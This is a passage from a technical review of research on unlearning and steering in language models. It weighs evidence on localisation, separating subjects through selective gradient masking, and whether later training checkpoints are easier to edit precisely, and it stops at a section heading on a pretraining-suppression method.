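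Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how they worded the sentence. They tried only a handful of facts, but anyone who used tracing to choose where to edit them would have picked a different layer for each wording.

### Unlearning in the right place

A rewrite score measures whether the new answer takes hold, but selectivity also depends on how much the edit damages other knowledge. Unlearning studies usually measure both. Several unlearning methods first score parameters by how much they seem to matter for the data to be forgotten, then train only the highest-scoring ones. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods with choosing parameters at random.

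Lee and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had learned 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors and had to forget 10% of them. Each method picked 10% of the model's value vectors, the lists of numbers that individual feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues then plotted retention against forgetting during unlearning and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. A random choice of vectors scored higher than all three methods on both models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.582, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

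The methods might have picked the wrong parameters, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they decided in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They first trained all of each model's parameters on the retain pairs. Then they chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget pairs. Finally, they unlearned the forget pairs by changing those same vectors and, separately, by changing a different random 10%.

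Unlearning in the right place rather than the wrong one made almost no difference. Across four unlearning methods and two models, every p-value was above 0.3, so chance could easily have produced gaps of that size. In one typical comparison, the score was 0.619 in the right place and 0.625 in the wrong one. Lee and colleagues also trained the feed-forward outputs directly to match those of a model that had never seen the forget pairs. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the right ones, so there are apparently many ways to make a network forget the same thing.

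Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used a similar design and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They took 1,200 invented people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, from the synthetic dataset PANORAMA and split them into six groups. They assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then continued pretraining two open models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could update every weight, but text about a group could update only that group's share. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set.

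Because Boglioni and colleagues knew the true location, they could score how precisely an unlearning method hit it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changed weights indiscriminately would score 0.5. The best existing method on this measure, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model. Gradient ascent scored 0.915 when the researchers confined it to the correct weights.

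The model edited with SimNPO still forgot almost as much as the one with the confined edit, which supports Lee and colleagues' finding that forgetting doesn't require editing the right weights. But SimNPO reduced general ability somewhat more, and the forgotten details were easier to recover. Boglioni and colleagues retrained each edited model on other invented people's details, then prompted it up to 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people. The model with the confined edit leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than the SimNPO model on numerical details.

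Lee and colleagues knew where the forget pairs were stored, but the same value vectors had also taken part in learning the retain pairs. In the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, the details to be kept had gone into different weights from the details to be removed. The confined edit's advantage may therefore come from this separation as much as from knowing where to edit. Part of it may also come from the unlearning objective, because the confined edit used a different one from SimNPO. Lee and colleagues changed only the location and kept the objective the same, so their experiment is a better test of localisation alone.

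### Localisation by mechanism

Some kinds of localisation work better than others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters recall which sport an athlete plays. Certain feed-forward layers first attach the sport to the athlete's name, a step they call fact lookup. Later components extract the sport and put it into the form the sentence needs. Causal tracing and similar methods tend to select the later components because these affect the output most directly.

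Guo and colleagues changed which sport models associated with each athlete by fine-tuning either the lookup layers or about the same number of parameters in components selected by causal tracing. Both edits worked on the original sentence, but the lookup edit carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. To test durability, they then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the lost answers after edits guided by tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. A probe on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing, which explains the gap.

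The gain in selectivity was smaller than the gain in durability. On a set of general facts, the other edits affected similar facts only slightly more than the lookup edit did. When the task was to change every athlete in one sport, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a positive result for removing knowledge of particular identities from models that handle both images and text. Training only the feed-forward blocks that tracing ranked highest improved both forgetting and retention. Training middle-ranked blocks caused too little forgetting, while training random or bottom-ranked blocks caused forgetting only as retention collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but changing them barely reduced what the model remembered. The successful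 blocks belonged to the type of component with the lowest overlap, so this result may also depend on separation.

The type of concept may explain some of the disagreement. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the circuits behind skills carried mainly by attention heads change drastically as a model trains further, so a location found beforehand is soon out of date. Factual knowledge, including the hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark, sits mostly in feed-forward blocks and moves much less. Similarly, Hakimi and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks kept general roles during pretraining while the set of specialised attention heads kept changing. An editor would therefore have a more stable target when removing a field of knowledge than when removing a skill.

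### The depth at which to remove a direction

A concept has a direction at many layers, so someone editing activations also has to decide where to remove it. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models. At each layer he measured the distance between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts and divided it by the typical spread within each set. The resulting curve often had several peaks. When it did, the directions at the shallow and deep peaks were only loosely aligned, with average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41 (1 would mean the same direction), so one concept can correspond to different directions at different depths.

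Henry's results did not support his prediction that the best place to remove a direction would be the middle of the region where the concept forms. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the direction persisted through the later layers, and removing it worked about equally well at any of those layers. Removing it at late layers did the least damage to the model's other abilities, presumably because fewer layers remained for the change to disturb. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models.

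These two groups of models also differ in age and design, so the way they encode concepts may not be the cause. Henry measured success by how much closer the two sets of activations became after the edit, and did not check whether the model's behaviour also changed. Even so, an edit did the least damage at a different layer from the one where the concept was forming.

### Routing a subject into its own parameters

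Lee and colleagues had to plant new facts to know where the facts were stored, as did Boglioni and colleagues. Testing entanglement requires control over how a whole subject is mixed with the rest of a model's knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues got that control by using Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a pretraining method that Shilov and colleagues designed as an alternative to data filtering when labels are unreliable.

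Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient used to update the parameters. In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter, so biology articles and football articles both change parameters throughout the network.

SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. In the models of Wybitul and colleagues, each of the 16 layers has 32 attention heads and 4,096 feed-forward neurons, and SGTM sets aside one head and 64 neurons per layer for biology. The treatment of each text then depends on its label:

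- Biology articles go through the whole network as usual. After the backward pass, SGTM sets the gradients of all the unreserved parameters to zero, so biology changes only the reserved ones.
- A random 10% of the other articles go through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero. The rest of the network has to predict this text without them, and the reserved parameters learn nothing from it.
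- The remaining 90% of the other articles train every parameter in the ordinary way.

Shilov and colleagues finish by setting the reserved parameters to zero permanently, which removes most of the biology with them.

SGTM is a variant of gradient routing, a method Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training different parameters on different data. Their version blocks gradients as they flow back through the activations in some layers. This also alters the gradients of parameters that are free to learn, and it still lets the matrices that write a feed-forward block's output to the residual stream learn from the target text. SGTM instead computes the full gradient and discards the unwanted part just before the update. Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish and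 preserved more English, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabeled.

Both methods depend on an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters have become good at the target subject, the model relies on them for unlabelled text on that subject, and training on that text mostly updates them, even though nothing restricts the updates to these parameters. In one test of SGTM, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had reached the rest of the network. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

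### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six otherwise identical models on English Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. They put the SGTM steps at the end because, if the steps had been spread at random through training, absorption would have separated biology substantially even with few of them. They kept the reserved parameters after training because they wanted SGTM only to separate biology from other subjects before they applied ordinary unlearning.

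They first checked that the separation was real. For about 1,000 articles from two subject areas at a time, they averaged the final-layer activations over each article, giving one point per article and one cloud of points per area. They then compared the clouds using three measures. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that also captures differences in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance is based on how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other.

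All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. The biggest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a mixed group (40% or less) and a separated group (60% or more). Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science, but only about two-thirds as far. The adjacent subjects and the rest, which SGTM treated alike, drifted apart too, but three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption pulled some of the unlabelled biology in medical and chemical articles towards the reserved parameters.

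They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) minimises

L = loss on retain text − λ × weighted loss on forget text

where the weights are larger for tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retain text while pushing the parameters θ away from their original values θ₀:

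L = loss on retain text − λ √( (1/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

Here n is the number of parameters. The third method was RMU, applied to the feed-forward weights of three layers. The table compares the most mixed model with the separated group after forget loss had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Retain cost of the most mixed model, as a multiple of the separated models' | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
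| WGA | about 4 | about 4 times higher in the most mixed model |
| WDR | about 1.3, with overlapping error ranges | same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

The effect went in the same direction for all three methods on retain text, which is good evidence that separation helps. The result for WDR may be weak because its objective contains no biology text, so biology fades only because the parameters move and nothing reinforces it. A method that doesn't target biology would gain less from having biology in one place.

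RMU did so little damage to any model that its results are harder to interpret. Its damage to retained knowledge was about a hundredth of WDR's, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the separated group although it belonged to the mixed group. On adjacent subjects, the RMU results overlapped too much to rank the models. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that they couldn't detect an order at that scale, though one may exist. A real edit is most likely to do harm on adjacent subjects, so this uncertainty matters to any developer who would choose RMU because it does little damage.

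### What else the training changed

The experiment held the data and the unlearning methods fixed, so neither can explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM changed more than entanglement.

I think the most important extra change is that, whenever SGTM was on, a tenth of the other text trained the network to work with its biology parameters switched off. Unlearning later damaged those same parameters, or at least the knowledge in them, but by then the network had learned to work without them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to do this, so removing a concept that separated naturally might do more damage than these results imply.

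SGTM also made biology more localised by forcing it into about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the feed-forward neurons. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from that concentration. Lee and colleagues' null result suggests that knowing where a concept is stored doesn't help much by itself, which favours entanglement as the explanation. However, they tested few facts, which the model had learned through brief fine-tuning.

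The models may also have differed in how much biology they had learned. During SGTM steps, labelled biology articles could change only the reserved parameters, which might have limited what the model learned from them. If so, a 0.4 rise in forget loss would mean that one model had lost a larger share of its biology knowledge than another.

Models trained with more SGTM also started it earlier, so either the amount or the timing could have caused the jump between the 40% and 60% models. If the early start caused it, subjects that become mixed in the first half of training may be hard to separate later. The six training runs, one for each level, can't settle this.

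Longer training would help in the same way only if ordinary pretraining separated subjects to a comparable degree. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this in OLMoE for broad domains, whose overlap stayed nearly constant after the first checkpoint. They measured shared neurons, while Wybitul and colleagues measured distances between activations, so the results can't be compared directly. Wybitul and colleagues' models were also small and trained only on Wikipedia.

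### Well-connected facts after unlearning

Other evidence on entanglement comes from models that nobody trained in a special way. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's connections to other facts predict whether it survives unlearning. They built two networks of names, one from the Harry Potter books and one from Wikipedia articles about US senators, and linked names that appear together in the text. They then scored each question by the names it contains:

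score = Σ (times the name appears in the question) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name)

The central names are a set of prominent characters or senators. A question that mentions several well-connected people gets a high score.

Before unlearning, models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then compared two unlearning methods. The first retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the specific facts. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so the best-connected facts were still the most likely to leak. The second combines gradient ascent on the forget text with a penalty for changing predictions on retain text. It reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject. After gradient ascent, the models seemed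 to lose the best-connected facts most thoroughly, and they more often made something up in their place.

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared parameters. A well-connected fact relies on parameters that many other forget facts also use, so gradient ascent on each of those facts damages it again. The generic-continuation method changes the answer but leaves the underlying associations intact. If they are right, shared parameters could also spread damage from forget facts to retained ones, which would fit the results of Wybitul and colleagues.

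To test whether the link was causal, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores without changing their meaning, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. After the generic-continuation method, raising the scores of low-scoring questions increased correct answers from 11% to 69%. After gradient ascent, the same kind of change reduced them from 13% to 4%.

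Rewriting a question to name another character is a weak test of how the model stores facts, because the added name is a clue that can help or mislead for reasons unrelated to shared parameters. The score also describes the question and the source text, whereas Wybitul and colleagues measured activations inside the model. Names that often appear together also tend to be common overall, and Krishnan and colleagues had already linked frequency to resistance.

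Some of the study's other numbers don't fit a reversal either. Among the questions chosen for rewriting, the models unlearned by gradient ascent answered 37% of the high-scoring ones correctly before the rewrite and 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation predicts. Questions framed as coming from an authority had the highest average scores, yet they raised the share of correct answers after gradient ascent in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The finding that connected facts behave differently under different methods looks safer than the claim that gradient ascent erases them best.

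Shah and colleagues scored only the facts they wanted to remove and checked the rest of each model with general tests. They did not measure whether well-connected facts about retained subjects were damaged more than isolated ones.

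## Are later checkpoints easier to edit precisely than earlier ones?

Wybitul and colleagues compared six models that differed in training method, so their results can't show how one ordinary model changes as it trains. Several other groups have edited models trained for different lengths of time. Their steering experiments measured little besides the effect on the target concept, and a study of noise and fine-tuning measured damage to the model without trying to edit a particular concept. The only study that measured both the effect on a target and the damage mainly used small image classifiers.

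### When steering starts to work

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* tracked six emotions through the pretraining of CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, because the base model didn't really answer prompts. For example, it continued an insult with an advertisement for a new music track.

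To find a direction for happiness, they paired a happy scenario (a friend pays you a compliment) with one showing another emotion (someone cuts in front of you in a queue). They ran 256 such pairs through the model and recorded the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the last token of each prompt. They used the first principal component of the differences h⁺ − h⁻, which is the direction along which the differences vary most, as the happiness direction v. To steer, they added 40v to the activations in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the replies on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

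Steering towards anger did almost nothing until about 68% of the way through training, and then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust responded later and more weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could write angry text on request well before steering towards anger worked, so the concept was there before the steering method could use it.

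The researchers call their measure of this process the Intervention Detector. For each held-out scenario, it computes the score

I = h · v

which is high when the activation h points along the extracted direction. Before 48% of training, the scores for anger looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, they were above 0.8 in the upper layers. The direction itself also changed abruptly around the time steering started to work, and emotions that became steerable earlier changed earlier. In plots of the activations, they formed more distinct clusters too.

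According to the study, anger and sadness become steerable at different times because their scenarios become linearly separable at different times. This describes the difference more than it explains it, since it leaves open why sadness separates later. The separability score is also not independent evidence, because it uses the same direction v as the steering. If principal component analysis picks up something other than anger at an early checkpoint, the score will be low and the steering will fail, even if a better method could have found a usable direction.

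The researchers found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where the effect is easier to judge because each question has a right answer. They extracted v from the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. Steering with v lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. The effect turned positive at about 65% of training on OpenBookQA (elementary science facts), 90% on RACE (reading comprehension) and 98% or later on the two halves of ARC.

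That early drop in accuracy is the study's closest measurement of damage, but it covers only the ability the researchers were trying to improve. They did not check whether steering towards anger also affected the model's knowledge of chemistry or increased fear. Examples from the finished chat model suggest that the damage can be severe. When the researchers steered 15 layers towards happiness at strength 60, the reply became repeated phrases about sharing and sunny weather. A late checkpoint that responds strongly to 40v might be easier to edit precisely, or it might just be more sensitive to steering in general.

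### Much earlier steering in another model

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that steering worked after only 0.22% of pretraining.

Their method avoids some of the problems above. Instead of fine-tuning the checkpoints, they gave each one a description of a character, such as a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and let it continue the story. A second model scored the continuations, and they kept only those that were coherent and showed the trait. They computed v in the usual way, from average activations rather than principal component analysis, and steered with

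h + c · μ · v / |v|

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c is the strength. They included μ because the length of activations changes substantially during pretraining. A fixed push like 40v may therefore be strong at one checkpoint and negligible at another, which could account for some of the late onset in CrystalCoder.

The timing differed by trait here as well. The effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour could still barely be steered at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to how common each trait is in the training text and how simple it is to express. The result also held in Apertus-8B, where steering worked from the earliest published checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. The true onset in OLMo could be earlier than 0.22%, because at earlier checkpoints the method found no text that was both coherent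 and in character.

The directions kept changing after they became usable. The earliest ones could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. (The harmfulness directions from Olmo 3's earliest checkpoints did so less reliably.) If two such different directions both make a model act more evil, successful steering is weak evidence that a direction isolates the concept. The early directions presumably contain a good deal besides evil.

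A selectivity test would look for that excess. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose c to keep the text coherent, which rules out the worst damage, and their main results measure the change in the trait itself. They did notice that the directions for evil and impolite moved in parallel during pretraining and may be intertwined. If so, an edit against one would probably affect the other at any checkpoint.

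Even the same finished model can look steerable or not depending on the procedure, so it's hard to say when a concept becomes steerable without specifying how it is being steered. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models towards honesty, reports a steering score of 0 for the OLMo-3 base model, possibly because a base model doesn't follow instructions. A version with further training in reasoning scored 6.4, and the final chat version scored 0.3.

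### The same disturbance harms later models more

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured the damage that the steering studies left out, though their edits targeted no particular concept. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, with a separate model for each amount of text. Public checkpoints, by contrast, usually come from one run in which the learning rate falls over time, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in learning rate as well as amount of training.

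They first added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters and measured how much the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose on web text. The rise grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate gave the same result. Measuring perplexity instead of loss doesn't explain this trend, because later models start from a lower perplexity, so an equal rise in perplexity is a larger rise in loss for them.

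Springer and colleagues explain the result with a simple network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the nth feature then changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ

The term −σₙ² is the gain from learning the feature, and 2dγ²σₙ is the extra harm from noise, which now disrupts that feature too. Strong early features are worth learning even if noise will follow, but once σₙ falls below 2dγ², each new feature makes the noisy network perform worse.

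The effect also appeared in a real model, OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Later checkpoints' greater sensitivity to random noise is a reason to doubt that they are easier to edit in general, but it doesn't settle the matter, because random noise is about the least selective edit there is. A targeted edit might need to change a late checkpoint's parameters less to produce the same amount of forgetting, which could cancel out the extra sensitivity. Springer and colleagues found something similar when they tuned the learning rate separately for each model. If the best learning rate fell quickly enough with more pretraining, the damage to web-text predictions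 did not necessarily grow. Part of the sensitivity also arises because a later model performs better to begin with, so its performance has further to fall.

### Unlearning before and after grokking

The strongest claim that longer training makes edits more precise comes from work on grokking. In grokking, a model fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones until, after much more training, its accuracy on new ones jumps. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared unlearning before and after the jump.

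Their main experiments used two image classifiers, a ResNet and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They saved one checkpoint where training would ordinarily stop and another after the jump, usually at around step 500,000. They tried to make the model forget 15% or 50% of the images in two of the classes, and used all the remaining images as retain data. They ran five unlearning methods on both checkpoints, with the same settings and three random seeds each.

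In one ResNet run, gradient ascent was also applied at many points during training. Before the jump, more training made selective forgetting worse. More memorization of the forget images remained after the edit, and accuracy on them stayed close to accuracy on the retain images, so the edit was barely selective. After the jump, accuracy on the forget images fell well below accuracy on the retain images and stopped fluctuating.

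One method the study applied to the CNN, SCRUB, trains a model to match its original outputs on retain data and diverge from them on forget data. When the forget set was 15% of the images, accuracy on it after SCRUB was 25.07% for the earlier checkpoint and 3.70% for the grokked one. But SCRUB also badly damaged both models. Accuracy on the retain images fell from 61% to 23% for the earlier checkpoint and from 100% to 27% for the grokked one. The grokked model forgot more but also lost more accuracy on the retain images, so these results can't show which edit was more selective.

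The ResNet results are better evidence. Liang and Li report accuracies after the edit, but the two checkpoints also differed before it. The earlier one had 79% accuracy on the retain images and 86% on the forget images, while the grokked one had 100% on both. The table therefore shows how many percentage points each edit removed, calculated from the published averages for the 15% case.

| Method | Earlier checkpoint: forget accuracy lost | Earlier checkpoint: retain accuracy lost | Grokked checkpoint: forget accuracy lost | Grokked checkpoint: retain accuracy lost |
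|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 4.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| ∇τ | 29.0 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.6 |

The grokked checkpoint clearly did better under ∇τ, which combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retain data, and under Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters that matter most for the forget data. With both methods, it forgot more and lost less of its other performance. SCRUB and gradient ascent also made the grokked checkpoint forget more than the earlier one, but they damaged it more, so we can't tell from those results how the two checkpoints compare at matched forgetting. SCRUB barely changed the earlier checkpoint.

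The Fisher method also left the grokked ResNet with 80.4% accuracy on the forget images and 80.9% on images it had never seen. These accuracies should be nearly equal in a model that never trained on the forget images. The result was weaker when half the images were to be forgotten. The earlier checkpoint then lost 17 points on the forget images and none on the retain images, while the grokked one lost 32 points on the forget images and 10 on the retain images.

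### Why grokking might help, and what else could explain the gain

Liang and Li explain the gain by comparing gradients. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on forget data, g_r the gradient on retain data and φ the angle between them. A small step of gradient ascent raises the forget loss in proportion to |g_f|² and the retain loss in proportion to |g_f||g_r| cos φ, so the damage for each unit of forgetting is roughly

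(|g_r| / |g_f|) cos φ

If the gradients for the target and retain data point the same way and have the same length, the edit harms the retain data as much as its target. If they are at right angles, a small edit does no harm to the retain data. The cosine of the angle between them, cos φ, fell from 0.990 before grokking to 0.521 after in the CNN, and from 0.999 to 0.426 in the ResNet. Liang and Li model this as a network splitting into modules. If each image uses a given module with probability p, and gradients within a shared module have correlation ρ, the expected correlation between two images' gradients is pρ. The measured values would then mean that each image uses about half of the modules.

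The explanation is plausible and fits the finding by Wybitul and colleagues that separation reduces damage. But the cosine doesn't measure the lengths of the gradients, which probably changed too, because a model that classifies every training image correctly has little left to learn from them.

The grokked models were also more accurate before editing. The grokked ResNet classified 81% of unseen images correctly, compared with 74% for the earlier checkpoint. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of structure, Liang and Li tested a third, spline-based model on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. It matched the grokked model's test accuracy of about 93%. After gradient ascent, its test accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 48% for the grokked model and 25% for the earlier checkpoint. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to make a model easy to edit.

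Reaching the jump took 5 to 6 times as much training as stopping early. Some of the benefit may be available without training for that long. An SVHN model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the parameters have little effect, kept 47% accuracy after gradient ascent, nearly matching the grokked model. But with ∇τ, it did no better than the early-stopped model. Liang and Li say they use grokking to find out which properties help unlearning, and do not recommend it as a training method.

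Forgetting some images of a class is also a different task from removing a concept. If one of the two classes were cats, the edit would target 15% of the cat photographs, and the model should keep what it learned from the other 85%, including the concept of a cat. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim as canceling the influence of particular data. Low accuracy on the forget images therefore doesn't show that the edit succeeded. On SVHN, a model that Liang and Li retrained from scratch without the forget images still classified 84% of them correctly, while gradient ascent reduced the grokked model's accuracy on them to 6.4%.

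The grokked model's advantage shrank when the forget images were spread over all ten classes. After gradient ascent, it still classified 61.4% of the forget images correctly, compared with 63.0% for the earlier model.

In their language experiment, Liang and Li instead compared examples within a single model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, for 100 passes through TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model as a whole never grokked, so they sorted individual examples. They called an example locally grokked if its loss fell by less than 0.01 between pass 20 and the end, and ungrokked if it fell by more than 0.5. They then unlearned each kind from the same finished model.

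Examples that the model had learned early were easier to remove, as measured by extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a short opening to reproduce the rest of an answer. With 50 examples to forget, gradient ascent reduced extraction strength from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early-learned examples and to 0.518 for the others. Removing the early-learned examples also did less damage to the retained answers, which fell from 0.649 to 0.605, compared with 0.556 when the others were removed. The differences were much smaller with RMU. The early-learned examples were not obviously easier, since both groups had about the same loss at the end of fine-tuning and the early-learned answers were slightly longer.

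But this compares early-learned and late-learned facts in one model at a single checkpoint, so it can't show whether the same fact becomes easier to remove as training proceeds.

It's also unclear whether a large language model goes through anything like grokking in pretraining. Grokking depends on many passes over a small dataset, while a pretraining corpus is so large that a model typically sees most of it once or a few times. Springer and colleagues studied conditions closer to pretraining, and their models became more fragile with further training.

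### Using an earlier checkpoint to edit a later one

Early checkpoints can be useful for editing a finished model even if they are hard to edit themselves. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Model State Arithmetic, which computes an edit on a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data and then applies it to the finished model.

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the early checkpoint and θ_D those of the finished model. The method fine-tunes θ₀ on the forget data, which gives new parameters θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector, an estimate of what the data does to a model. If there is retain data, the method continues fine-tuning on a sample of it to reach θ₂. The edited model is

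θ_D − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

where α and β set the strength of the two corrections.

An older method, the task vector, uses the same subtraction but computes the forget vector from the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a poorer estimate because the finished model has already absorbed the forget data, and the vector mixes the data's effect with other knowledge. Their results on TOFU, with 10% of the invented authors to forget, fit this argument. Both methods kept 82% of the answers about the other authors, but the task vector removed 53% of the answers about the forgotten authors, while Model State Arithmetic removed 84% when it used the last checkpoint before training on the TOFU data.

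Another experiment tested how far back the checkpoint could be, using snapshots of OLMo-2-7B. The model was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens before it was trained on the data to be removed. The table shows three of the tests. In RESTOR, the model is trained on false statements about well-known people, and the removal succeeds if the model gives the true answers again. In MUSE-Books, the model has to forget 4 of 29 books.

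| Checkpoint used for the forget vector | TOFU: forgotten authors' answers removed | TOFU: other authors' answers kept | RESTOR: accuracy | MUSE-Books: knowledge of the other books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | 78% | 64% | 45.7% | 0.51 |
| 2,207 billion | 76% | 85% | 46.2% | 0.45 |
| 3,691 billion | 83% | 85% | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| 3,859 billion | 82% | 83% | 47.6% | 0.59 |
| Last before the unwanted data | 84% | 82% | 47.8% | 0.65 |
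| Model that never saw the unwanted data | 99% | 100% | 49.8% | 0.67 |

The method worked with snapshots hundreds of billions of tokens old, but on TOFU and MUSE-Books the oldest ones did more damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. On RESTOR, where the model scored 37.6% before the edit, even the edit using the oldest snapshot recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues suggest this is because false facts change the parameters in a distinctive way.

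The researchers applied every edit to the finished model and varied only the checkpoint they calculated it from, so this result isn't evidence that later checkpoints can be edited more precisely. An edit calculated from a much earlier checkpoint may fit the finished model badly just because the parameters have changed so much.

The method also needs a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the unwanted data. That's easy to find when the data arrived in fine-tuning, as in all of these tests, but harder for a subject like virology, which turns up throughout a pretraining corpus. A checkpoint saved before any virology may have learned hardly anything. Rezaei and colleagues leave the position and frequency of the unwanted data within pretraining to future work.

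### The missing comparison

None of the steering and unlearning studies uses one method to remove the same subject from checkpoints across a large pretraining run and then compares the damage at equal levels of forgetting. The experiment would be fairly simple. Liang and Li came closest in design when they ran gradient ascent throughout a ResNet's training, but they were trying to remove only a handful of photographs.

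The materials to test this on a language model already exist. The OLMo and Pythia families have published checkpoints, and Wybitul and colleagues have shown how to build a retain-forget frontier for biology. A researcher would need to build one at each checkpoint, measuring retention on adjacent subjects such as medicine as well as on general text.

To also measure how much the loss should rise at each checkpoint when the subject is completely removed, she would need a second pretraining run on the same corpus without the subject, with checkpoints at the same ages. Because the learning rate falls over the course of a single run, she would also want a few shorter runs that end at different token counts, as Springer and colleagues had.

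With ten checkpoints, six strengths and five random seeds, the comparison takes 300 edits for each method. Each edit takes very little compute compared with pretraining, so the second pretraining run, without the subject, would use most of the compute.

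## Does suppressing a subject during pretraining work better if it starts later?

The most detailed experiment on when to start editing a language model during training is Glarou and Jaggi's 2026 test of DETER, a method for suppressing a subject during pretraining. It only indirectly tests whether models become easier to edit later in training, because the model keeps training after every edit and the main result is about tamper resistance. Starting later made the suppression harder to undo, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of biology more. Biology was the subject closest to the target among those the model was meant to keep.

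### How DETER works

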